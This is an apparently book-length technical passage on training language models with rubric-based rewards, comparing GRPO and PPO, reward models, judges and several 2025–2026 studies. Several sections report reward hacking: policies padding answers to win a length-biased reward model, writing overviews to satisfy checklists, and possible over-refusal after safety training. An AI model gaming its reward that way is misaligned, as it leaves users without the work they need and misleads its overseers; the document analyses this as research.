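### What grading costs

Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with 8 answers each, and training runs for 300 steps. The scorer must then grade 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 answers. PPO also needs a reward for every answer, but with a critic it can learn from one answer per prompt, so the scorer would grade only 19,200 answers for the same prompts.

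A small reward model can score either number of answers on the institution's own hardware, reading each answer once and returning a score. A judge is usually a much larger model that reads both the criteria and the answer, then writes its verdicts token by token. At the frontier price of 50 dollars per million output tokens, a judge that writes 200 tokens per answer would cost about 1,500 dollars for 153,600 answers and about 190 dollars for 19,200, excluding any charge for input.

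Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed two scorers in otherwise identical GRPO runs on science questions. One, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a verdict on each criterion. The other used a small classifier to predict each verdict from the internal activations of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without generating text. Over 25,600 training answers, the larger judge took 3.3 seconds per answer and the classifier 0.31 seconds. At those rates, judging 153,600 answers would take 141 hours with the first and 13 hours with the second.

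The runs differed much less in elapsed time, at 11.2 and 8.9 hours, because the judging calls ran in parallel and both runs still had to generate answers and update the policy. On 100 test questions, the policy trained with the cheaper scorer scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the other, although the confidence intervals overlap.

With 7.5 criteria per question, judging each criterion separately takes about 1.15 million calls for 153,600 answers. A judge can instead assess the whole rubric in one call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that separate calls cost 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the judge. *RubricEM* (2026), which grades long agent runs, estimates that joint scoring cuts judging costs by 60–70%. However, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that batching judgements generally made them worse and less useful for training.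 A local judge is another way to save, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) predicts that one would remove much of the extra training time its method needs.

### Credit within an answer

A single advantage per answer fits poorly with a standard made up of several criteria. An answer can score above its group's average and still fail a criterion that other answers met. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, show that the advantage splits exactly into one part per criterion if GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. For answer $i$ and criterion $j$, with positive weights $s_j$, that part is

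$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{\sum_\ell s_\ell}\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and $\bar z_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. In the chest-pain group, answer B told the man to chew an aspirin and call an ambulance, and answer C also named a heart attack. Neither asked about allergies and bleeding first.

| Criterion | Share of group meeting it | Credit in B | Credit in C |
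|---|---|---|---|
| Names a heart attack | 0.50 | −0.167 | +0.167 |
| Says to call an ambulance | 0.75 | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Asks about allergies and bleeding | 0.25 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Whole answer | | −0.167 | +0.167 |

Every token in B gets −0.167, including the correct advice to call an ambulance, while every token in C gets +0.167, including the premature advice to take aspirin. When Zhu and colleagues trained on medical questions, 54.6% of answers had at least one criterion whose credit was opposite in sign to the answer's overall advantage.

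Their method directs each criterion's credit towards the relevant tokens without a critic. It runs the policy over the finished answer with and without the criterion in the prompt, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change at each position. Tokens where the probabilities change most get the largest weights. The weights average 1 across the answer, so each criterion keeps its average credit per token. A token's advantage is the sum of each criterion's credit times its weight. If the aspirin advice in C had a weight of 4 for the allergies criterion and 0.5 for the other two, its advantage would be 0.167 × 0.5 + 0.083 × 0.5 − 0.083 × 4 = −0.21, and training would discourage it. To limit computation, the method calculates these weights only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each answer and spreads the other criteria's credit evenly across the tokens.

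With token weighting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.5% on seven medical and science tests, compared with 60.3% after ordinary rubric training. Shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered the average to 53.1%, below the 55.3% measured before training, so the gain depends on finding the right tokens. The same judge graded both training and test answers, which may favour the trained models. Accuracy also rose from 73.8% to 77.6% on medical examination questions, where the judge only had to check the final choice. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) adds token-level advantages to GRPO's answer-level advantage for the same purpose.

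### When a critic pays for itself

A critic can also separate good passages from bad ones. Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, that tested when this makes a critic worth using. PPO and GRPO used the same objective to update the policy but computed advantages differently. The runs covered simulated control tasks, mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and command-line tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO sampled up to 16, but both used the same total number of answers per update.

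They also varied how far PPO relied on the critic. For the first token of a long answer, the actual final reward had a weight of about 0.005% under heavy reliance, 14% under moderate reliance and 51% under light reliance. Estimates that used the critic's later predictions made up the rest. The average test scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
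|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 billion parameters) | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Command line (4 billion parameters) | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

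PPO did better than GRPO when each update used few answers. GRPO caught up with the versions of PPO that relied moderately or lightly on the critic by 1,024 answers per update in mathematics and 2,048 in command-line tasks. In mathematics, it also overtook the version that relied heavily on the critic.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two properties of an estimated gradient. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, so $c = 1$ means no systematic error in direction. Its noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. For an update based on $B$ answers, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

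$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

In an invented example, GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$, and PPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. The formula gives 0.45 for GRPO and 0.52 for PPO with 500 answers, and 0.89 and 0.85 with 8,000. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 3,300 answers because more answers average out the noise but cannot correct the critic's systematic errors. On longer tasks, GRPO needs more answers to overtake PPO. In a simulated running robot, its noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 to 200 actions. The measurements of $c$ and $\nu$ come only from the control tasks, although the language models' scores follow the same pattern.

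Which method needs less computation also depends on batch size. On the command-line tasks, moderate-reliance PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). With 2,048 answers, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation. These figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours of initial critic training, which the PPO runs shared. For an institution training a single model, including it would raise PPO's total from 91 GPU-hours to about 141. But grading was almost free because answer keys and automatic tests supplied the rewards. With an expensive judge, PPO's fourfold saving in graded runs would matter more.

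The command-line results come from one training run per setting, and each task used only one starting model, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

### A more reliable critic

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, set out in August 2026 to make the critic itself more stable. They began with standard PPO and changed one component at a time, using 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full marks on such problems, but standard PPO's reward collapsed. Their recipe makes five changes:

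- It limits the absolute change in a token's probability. PPO's usual 20% limit lets a probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012.
- It keeps the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the critic's raw output $z$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$, so it can never predict 1.4.
- It trains the critic on the final reward alone. The usual target can include the critic's own earlier predictions, which makes a poor critic look accurate.
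- It leaves the advantages at their original size. Many PPO implementations divide them by the batch's standard deviation, which magnifies small errors once the policy has little left to learn, much as GRPO magnifies near-ties.
- It adjusts reliance on the critic to the answer's length, so that the final reward has about the same weight at the start of long and short answers.

The critic can also receive information that the policy never gets, such as a reference answer or the rubric. A critic given the hospital's three criteria could lower its prediction as soon as an answer recommended aspirin without asking about allergies. The rubric does not depend on the policy's answer, so using it in a baseline does not bias the gradient. The gradient can still be biased if the advantage also relies on the critic's later predictions. The critic is used only in training, so the finished model does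 not need the rubric.

On about 40,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, the critic-based recipe with one answer per prompt outperformed Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. It also outperformed Dr. GRPO when training one 30-billion-parameter model and roughly matched it when training another. Both methods used the same total number of answers, so the critic-based runs covered 16 times as many prompts per step and needed as much grading. The advantage in mathematics seems to conflict with the ties Wei and colleagues found, but their answers were much shorter and their critics lacked some of the recipe's changes.

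The experiment with rubric rewards is closer to professional standards. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended prompts, with a frozen Qwen model of the same size as the judge. The model learned faster with their recipe than with either Dr. GRPO or a critic without the bounded predictions and unnormalised advantages, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached comparable performance. Giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy, possibly because the task was too simple. They also acknowledge that comparing methods at the same number of answers doesn't account for the critic's memory and computation.

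Hidden information helped more in a longer task. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell per turn, over up to 32,768 tokens. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean, but a critic that received the solved grid did better than both. They also tested a compromise for cases without a solution to hand:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{RLOO}} + \rho V.$$

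Here $b_{\text{RLOO}}$ is the average reward of the other answers and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and rises if the critic makes reward predictions more accurate. This mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

### Short answers and long consultations

A reply to a single medical or legal question resembles the shorter mathematics tasks more than the command-line ones. With 64 prompts and 8 answers each, an update uses 512 answers. In the mathematics runs, the best critic led by 0.8 points at 256 answers and had no lead at 1,024, so an institution could expect a critic to add less than a point. That gain hardly justifies running a second network on one or two graphics cards if a small reward model does the grading. A critic becomes more attractive if the institution has to pay for a large judge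 model and can afford only a few dozen answers per update. The estimate assumes that domain rewards are about as noisy as rewards based on answer keys, which is optimistic for a learned reward model.

A long consultation is more like the command-line tasks. Suppose a model exchanges ten messages with a simulated patient and receives one score at the end. A question it failed to ask in its third message may decide the score, but GRPO gives all ten messages the same credit. Each conversation is also slow to generate and expensive to grade, so batches are small. Critics did best under these conditions, and the Sudoku result suggests that giving the critic the rubric could help further. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues trained on consultations, where the patient's replies add another source of variation.

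Grading each message separately would assign credit more finely without a critic. *DRACO* (2026) does this for agents that write code over many turns. Its judge links passed and failed criteria to particular steps, and every token in a step gets the same advantage, based on the step's quality. In a consultation, training could then penalise the third message and still reward a sound recommendation in the tenth, but the judge would have to identify where each criterion was met or missed.

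## Turning a professional standard into a reward model

GRPO needs a numerical score for every answer, but a domain standard is a list of written criteria. Experts cannot grade tens of thousands of answers during a training run, so a program has to apply the criteria. An institution can train a small network to predict the experts' scores, train a language model to write out grades, or give the criteria to a general language model that has not been trained to grade.

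### Three kinds of scorer

The cheapest scorer is an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers and generates no words. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has about 125 million parameters in its base version. The question and the answer go in together, and an added output layer returns $K$ scores between 0 and 1, one for each criterion. Training needs $N$ answers that experts have already scored, and it adjusts the encoder's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error:

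$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat s_{k}(x_n, y_n) - s_{nk}\big)^2,$$

where $s_{nk}$ is the experts' score for answer $n$ on criterion $k$ and $\hat s_k$ is the prediction. Answer B in the chest-pain group meets only the ambulance criterion, so experts would score it 0, 1 and 0. Predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 give an error of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. The average prediction, and so the reward, would be 0.4 instead of 0.33.

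An encoder produces all the scores in one pass, so it adds little computation to training. It suits criteria that apply to every question, such as politeness, better than those that apply to very few, such as asking about allergies before suggesting aspirin. Each new criterion also needs its own scored examples and another round of training.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes the grades as text. Its input contains the question, the answer and the criteria $c$, and its output is a grade for each criterion, often after a short explanation. Training is SFT on example grades $g$, with the loss

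$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(g_t \mid x, y, c, g_{<t}).$$

A program then extracts the grades and combines them. Clinicians can read the explanations, and the model can attempt new criteria because they are part of its input. However, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct grade. If that grade is 5, the loss treats a 4 as no better than a 1, whereas squared error would penalise a 1 sixteen times as much as a 4. A generative model is also much slower than an encoder. Some professions now have their own reward models, such as ClinRM for psychiatry and Edu-RM for teaching.

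A judge needs no training. It receives the question, the answer and a rubric, sometimes with a reference answer or a source document, and writes its verdicts. The institution doesn't have to collect thousands of scored answers, but it does need suitable rubrics, usually a much larger model, and some expert scores to check whether the judge is right.

### Measuring agreement with experts

For numerical scores, a common measure is $R^2$, calculated on answers held back from training:

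$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (\hat s_n - s_n)^2}{\sum_n (s_n - \bar s)^2}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the experts' mean score. The scale is the same as for a critic's explained variance, where 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.85, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$ times the standard deviation of the experts' scores.

GRPO only compares answers to the same question, but $R^2$ is normally calculated across answers to all questions. Suppose 80% of the variance in experts' scores lies between questions, because almost all models answer some questions badly, and 20% lies between answers to the same question. If the scorer's errors are independent from answer to answer, an overall $R^2$ of 0.85 corresponds to only about 1 − 0.15/0.20 = 0.25 within a question.

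Two other measures use only the order of the answers. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ answers is $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the scorer's and the expert's ranks for answer $i$. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the expert prefer the same answer. If a scorer ranks the four chest-pain answers correctly except for swapping B and C, the rank correlation is 0.8 and pairwise agreement is five out of six. Guessing would give a rank correlation of about 0 and pairwise agreement of about 50%.

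Gunjal and colleagues used pairwise agreement to test judges on 3,027 medical questions. Each pair contained an answer that clinicians had approved and a version that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately made worse. Giving the judge a rubric improved its accuracy at every model size, and small judges gained the most. The test measures whether a judge can spot planted flaws, which may be easier than ranking two mediocre answers from a small policy.

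*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 scorers on 1,865 general prompts. Most prompts had one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25% on these. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge without extra training, scored 79.5%. These 2025 results show that a small trained scorer can compete with a far larger general model.

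One part of that benchmark is directly relevant to GRPO's trouble with near-ties. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, and it tests whether a scorer's gap between right and wrong answers is larger than its gaps among the right ones. If a scorer consistently rated "red" slightly above "green", GRPO would train the policy to say "red" almost every time.

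### Agreement on the policy's own answers

All these measures depend on which answers the experts scored. Suppose a hospital tests its scorer on 1,000 answers, of which 30 ask about allergies, all before recommending aspirin. A scorer that only detects the word "allergies" gives the same scores as the experts every time. Because the word earns a point, training makes it more common, including in answers that recommend aspirin before asking about allergies. Experts would not give these answers the point, but the original test could not reveal the error because it contained no such answers.

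Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the training answers matters in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five weaker ones to imitate it, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy itself. The reward model trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from such models, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of pairs from other models correctly and 66.0% of pairs from the policy. A standard benchmark would favour the first, but reward models with that accuracy profile improved the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

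They also built a scorer that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. Policies improved more slowly with it than with less accurate scorers. These runs used RLOO, in which the size of a reward gap affects the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would cancel an even compression within the group, so this result applies mainly to methods that skip this step.

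Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well each one picked the best of 16 finished answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 of them with PPO, which changes what the policy writes instead of choosing among its finished answers. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Even a reward model with a high benchmark score gave much worse results if it started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy did, or had trained on different kinds of prompts.

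Other benchmarks also predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. An institution therefore learns more from having its experts score a few hundred of its own policy's answers, and repeating this during training, than from a public ranking.

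### Four safety criteria and one small encoder

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (March 2025), Li, Li and colleagues combined an encoder with GRPO. They collected 7,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, with responses that human annotators had scored for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained a RoBERTa encoder to predict the four scores by minimising squared error. It achieved an average $R^2$ of 0.85 on 1,000 held-out examples, and its parameters were then kept fixed.

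The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each of 6,000 training prompts, the policy wrote four answers, and each answer's reward weighted its four predicted scores equally. LoRA made it possible to train even the largest model on a single graphics card. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty and instead inspected the outputs to check that the model had not drifted too far. They then scored each model's answers to 1,000 other prompts from the same collection. The last column of the table shows the average, recalculated from the four scores.

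| Model | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety | Printed average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B before | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.5B after | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 7B before | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| 7B after | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.755 |
| 14B before | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
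| 14B after | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.787 | 0.788 |

Safety improved most at every size. The printed averages for the smallest model do not match its four scores, and correcting them raises its gain from 0.12 to 0.14. A larger problem is that the encoder that supplied the training reward also produced every number in the table. The table therefore shows that GRPO raised the proxy score, as it is designed to, but not whether the answers improved by the annotators' standard.

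The only independent evidence is a small human comparison. Three annotators compared the 7B model's answers to 100 test prompts before and after training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's answer in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%, and had no preference in 18%. The preference is clear despite the small sample. The comparison covered only one model size, and it measured only overall preference, so it does not show which of the four criteria improved.

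The prompts also limit what the result shows. When asked how to get past facial recognition at a secure building, the original 7B model described several methods, while the trained one, as intended, refused and offered to discuss general security. But every test prompt was an attempt to provoke an unsafe answer, so the test could not show whether the model had also started refusing ordinary requests. Li and colleagues point to the higher actionability scores as a sign that it had not, but those scores came from the same encoder.

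They present GRPO as an alternative that needs less compute than PPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They ran neither PPO nor DPO, saying that a full comparison was beyond their resources. Their results therefore provide no evidence that GRPO performed better or needed less compute on this task.

### Whether correct ranking is enough

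Li and colleagues argue that GRPO works with an imperfect reward model if that model ranks answers correctly, and that normalising within the group cancels shared biases. The chest-pain group shows how far this holds. Each row gives the group's advantages under a different scorer.

| Scorer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
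| Adds 0.2 to every answer | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Adds 0.4 to B only | −1.63 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Correct order, wrong spacing (0, 0.8, 0.9, 1) | −1.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Only a bias that all the answers share cancels out. If the scorer adds 0.4 to B, perhaps because B sounds more sympathetic, B overtakes C and training makes B more likely. A safety scorer that rewards every polite refusal would have this kind of bias whenever a group contains both refusals and helpful answers.

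The last row shows that even a perfect ranking can reverse the sign of an update. B is the second-worst answer, but it scores above the group mean because A scores far below the rest. A correct ranking guarantees only that the best answer gets a positive advantage and the worst a negative one, which covers every answer in a group of two but not in a group of four. The claim is still partly right, since better answers get larger advantages and the update as a whole favours quality.

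Li and colleagues also acknowledge that near-equal rewards can produce large advantages. They expect little harm because they rarely saw such groups, and the answers within each one are about equally good. That expectation holds for random errors, but a frozen encoder's errors are consistent, so it could favour the same irrelevant feature each time.

### One score or four

To test whether separate criteria help, Li and colleagues trained another reward model that predicted only the combined score, and used it to train the 0.5B policy. Safety was 0.72, compared with 0.70 in the main run, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the policy refused somewhat more often than necessary. They conclude that scoring the four criteria separately kept the objectives in balance.

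The arithmetic does not support this explanation. In the main run, GRPO never received the four scores separately, only their equally weighted sum. The prediction that minimises squared error is the expected score given the question and answer, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \,\Big|\, x,y\Big] = \tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathbb{E}[s_k \mid x,y].$$

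An accurate single-score model would therefore have given every answer the same reward as an accurate four-score model. A safe but meaningless answer would have lost the same number of points under both.

The two reward models may still have differed in accuracy. Predicting four labels gives an encoder more information to learn from, which can improve its predictions with only a few thousand examples. The difference of 0.02 could also be chance, since the ablation report describes a single comparison. Separate scores do let the institution see which criterion is falling and change its weight.

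### A scorer for long answers

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter encoder that grades long answers. It receives a reference answer and the policy's answer together and returns one score. Its training data was about 19,000 answers with quality ratings $s$ from 1 to 5, rescaled to $(s-1)/4$, and the loss was again squared error.

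Li, Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on questions and instructions from the web and other general sources. They compared PrefBERT with three other rewards: ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer; BERTScore, which compares word meanings numerically; and GRM, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters that uses no reference answer. GPT-4 then graded the 3-billion-parameter policies from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also graded a sample covering 150 prompts, without seeing the models' names.

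| Training of the 3B policy | GPT-4's grade | Human grade | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT on reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 graded the GRM policy highest among the trained models, but people graded it well below the untrained model. GRM gave longer answers higher rewards, and by step 60 the policy's answers were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 was told to consider conciseness but still graded these answers highly. It agreed with people on the other policies, so comparing their grades on those policies would not have revealed this problem.

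PrefBERT's policy received the highest human grade among the 3B models, although its lead over ROUGE-L was small. Its printed overall grade of 3.36 cannot be the average of its grades on the three sets of questions, which run from 3.5 to 3.6. People graded 51% of the policy's answers 4 or higher, compared with 38% of the untrained model's.

PrefBERT thus did better than a reward model twenty times its size, but the two also differed in training data and in access to a reference answer, so the comparison does not show why PrefBERT did better. Its main practical limit is that it needs a reference answer. A hospital would have to write one for every training question, though not for questions that the finished model answers.

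### Rubrics for individual questions

An untrained judge can apply different criteria to every question. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer as a guide. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven items, each in one of four categories with a fixed weight:

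| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why only part of the deficit is corrected | important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | optional | 0.3 |
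| Avoids the error of ignoring the risk of overcorrection | pitfall | 0.9 |

In the explicit version of the method, the judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's values and interprets the deficit, but recommends the full 780, would score 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. It would gain probability in a group whose other answers scored lower, even though it advises five times the recommended dose. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, but its reward is harder to trace to particular criteria.

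Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment they used 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
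| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own if the model had a reference answer to work from. This could save an institution much of its experts' time, since writing one good answer is easier than listing and weighting every criterion. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics for individual questions. The weights mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

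Rubrics also made small judges more useful for training. Policies trained on a different set of questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it did not. The Qwen judge fits on local hardware, yet with rubrics it produced a slightly higher-scoring policy than GPT-4o-mini, a stronger hosted model, did without them (25.3%).

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the main medical results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. This is less of a problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Models trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than models trained with grades from a judge without a rubric.

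### Checklists and trained reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 general user requests. For each request, the model received answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. Training on these checklists gave better results than training on checklists drawn from the request alone.

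The same model graded each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the grades were averaged. Where code could verify an item, such as whether the answer contains a given word, the score also included a small program's result. Training used DPO, so the policy did not keep generating new answers for the scorer to grade, as it would under GRPO. The comparison therefore tests the scorers under less optimisation pressure than GRPO would.

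| Reward for a 7B Qwen model | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a 27B reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, an 8B reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet detailed instructions, while the other two tests compare a model's answers to general requests with another model's answers. Only the checklist reward improved all four scores. Skywork did better on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the results. Checklists have the advantage on tasks with explicit requirements, and professional standards resemble such requirements.

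Accuracy again did not predict the outcome. On the original RewardBench, the checklist scorer chose the better answer in 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork and 97.3% and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Because its safety accuracy was low, an institution should not rely on this kind of checklist to catch dangerous answers.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, because the overview satisfied the checklist. The remedy was to add an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

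Grading took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, about thirty times as long as training the policy. Reducing the number of attempts from 25 to five cut this to 40 hours but made results less consistent on the hardest requirements. The process graded only two answers per request, so GRPO with 16 would need eight times as many grades for the same requests.

### Grading against documents the policy never reads

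A judge can also receive evidence that the policy lacks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents in an American government collection. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote questions about them, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the questions without the passage, while a 20-billion-parameter judge graded the answers with both the passage and the rubric. A law firm could similarly have a judge check answers against its precedents, which the model would have to recall unaided.

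Each training step covered 64 questions with 32 answers each, which required 2,048 judge calls. On questions held back from training, Llama scored 26.1% of the available points before training, 41.8% after SFT and 71.7% after GRPO.

Bhattarai and colleagues also explain why several criteria can give a steadier reward than one. If the judge's errors on each criterion are independent with variance $\tau^2$, the error in the weighted average has variance

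$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}.$$

For the seven weights in the bicarbonate rubric, the fraction is 4.37/28.09, or 0.16, so the typical error falls to about 40% of the error on a single criterion. Averaging does not reduce errors that the criteria share, such as those from a judge that scores confident writing too highly on all seven.

The same judge supplied the training reward and graded the held-out answers, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not measure its agreement with people. They acknowledge that the 71.7% does not rule out an answer style that exploits this judge. Four tests with fixed answers offer separate evidence:

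| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest questions) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The largest gains were in science, the subject of the training documents. The original model scored no better than guessing on GPQA, whose questions have four options, so part of the gain there could come from giving answers in the required form. The figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that the policy learned more than how to score well with its judge, though much less than the 46-point rise on the rubrics would imply.

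### A legal test with 51 training cases

Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues work, describes on its website a test of the implicit method in law. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to set out the legal issue, the rule and its application, and predict which side won. One case asked whether counting a shop's stock with specialised equipment qualified for a West Virginia tax exemption for electronic data processing. A judge with access to the real outcome graded the reasoning on its correctness, coverage of the facts, citations and use of the relevant statutes.

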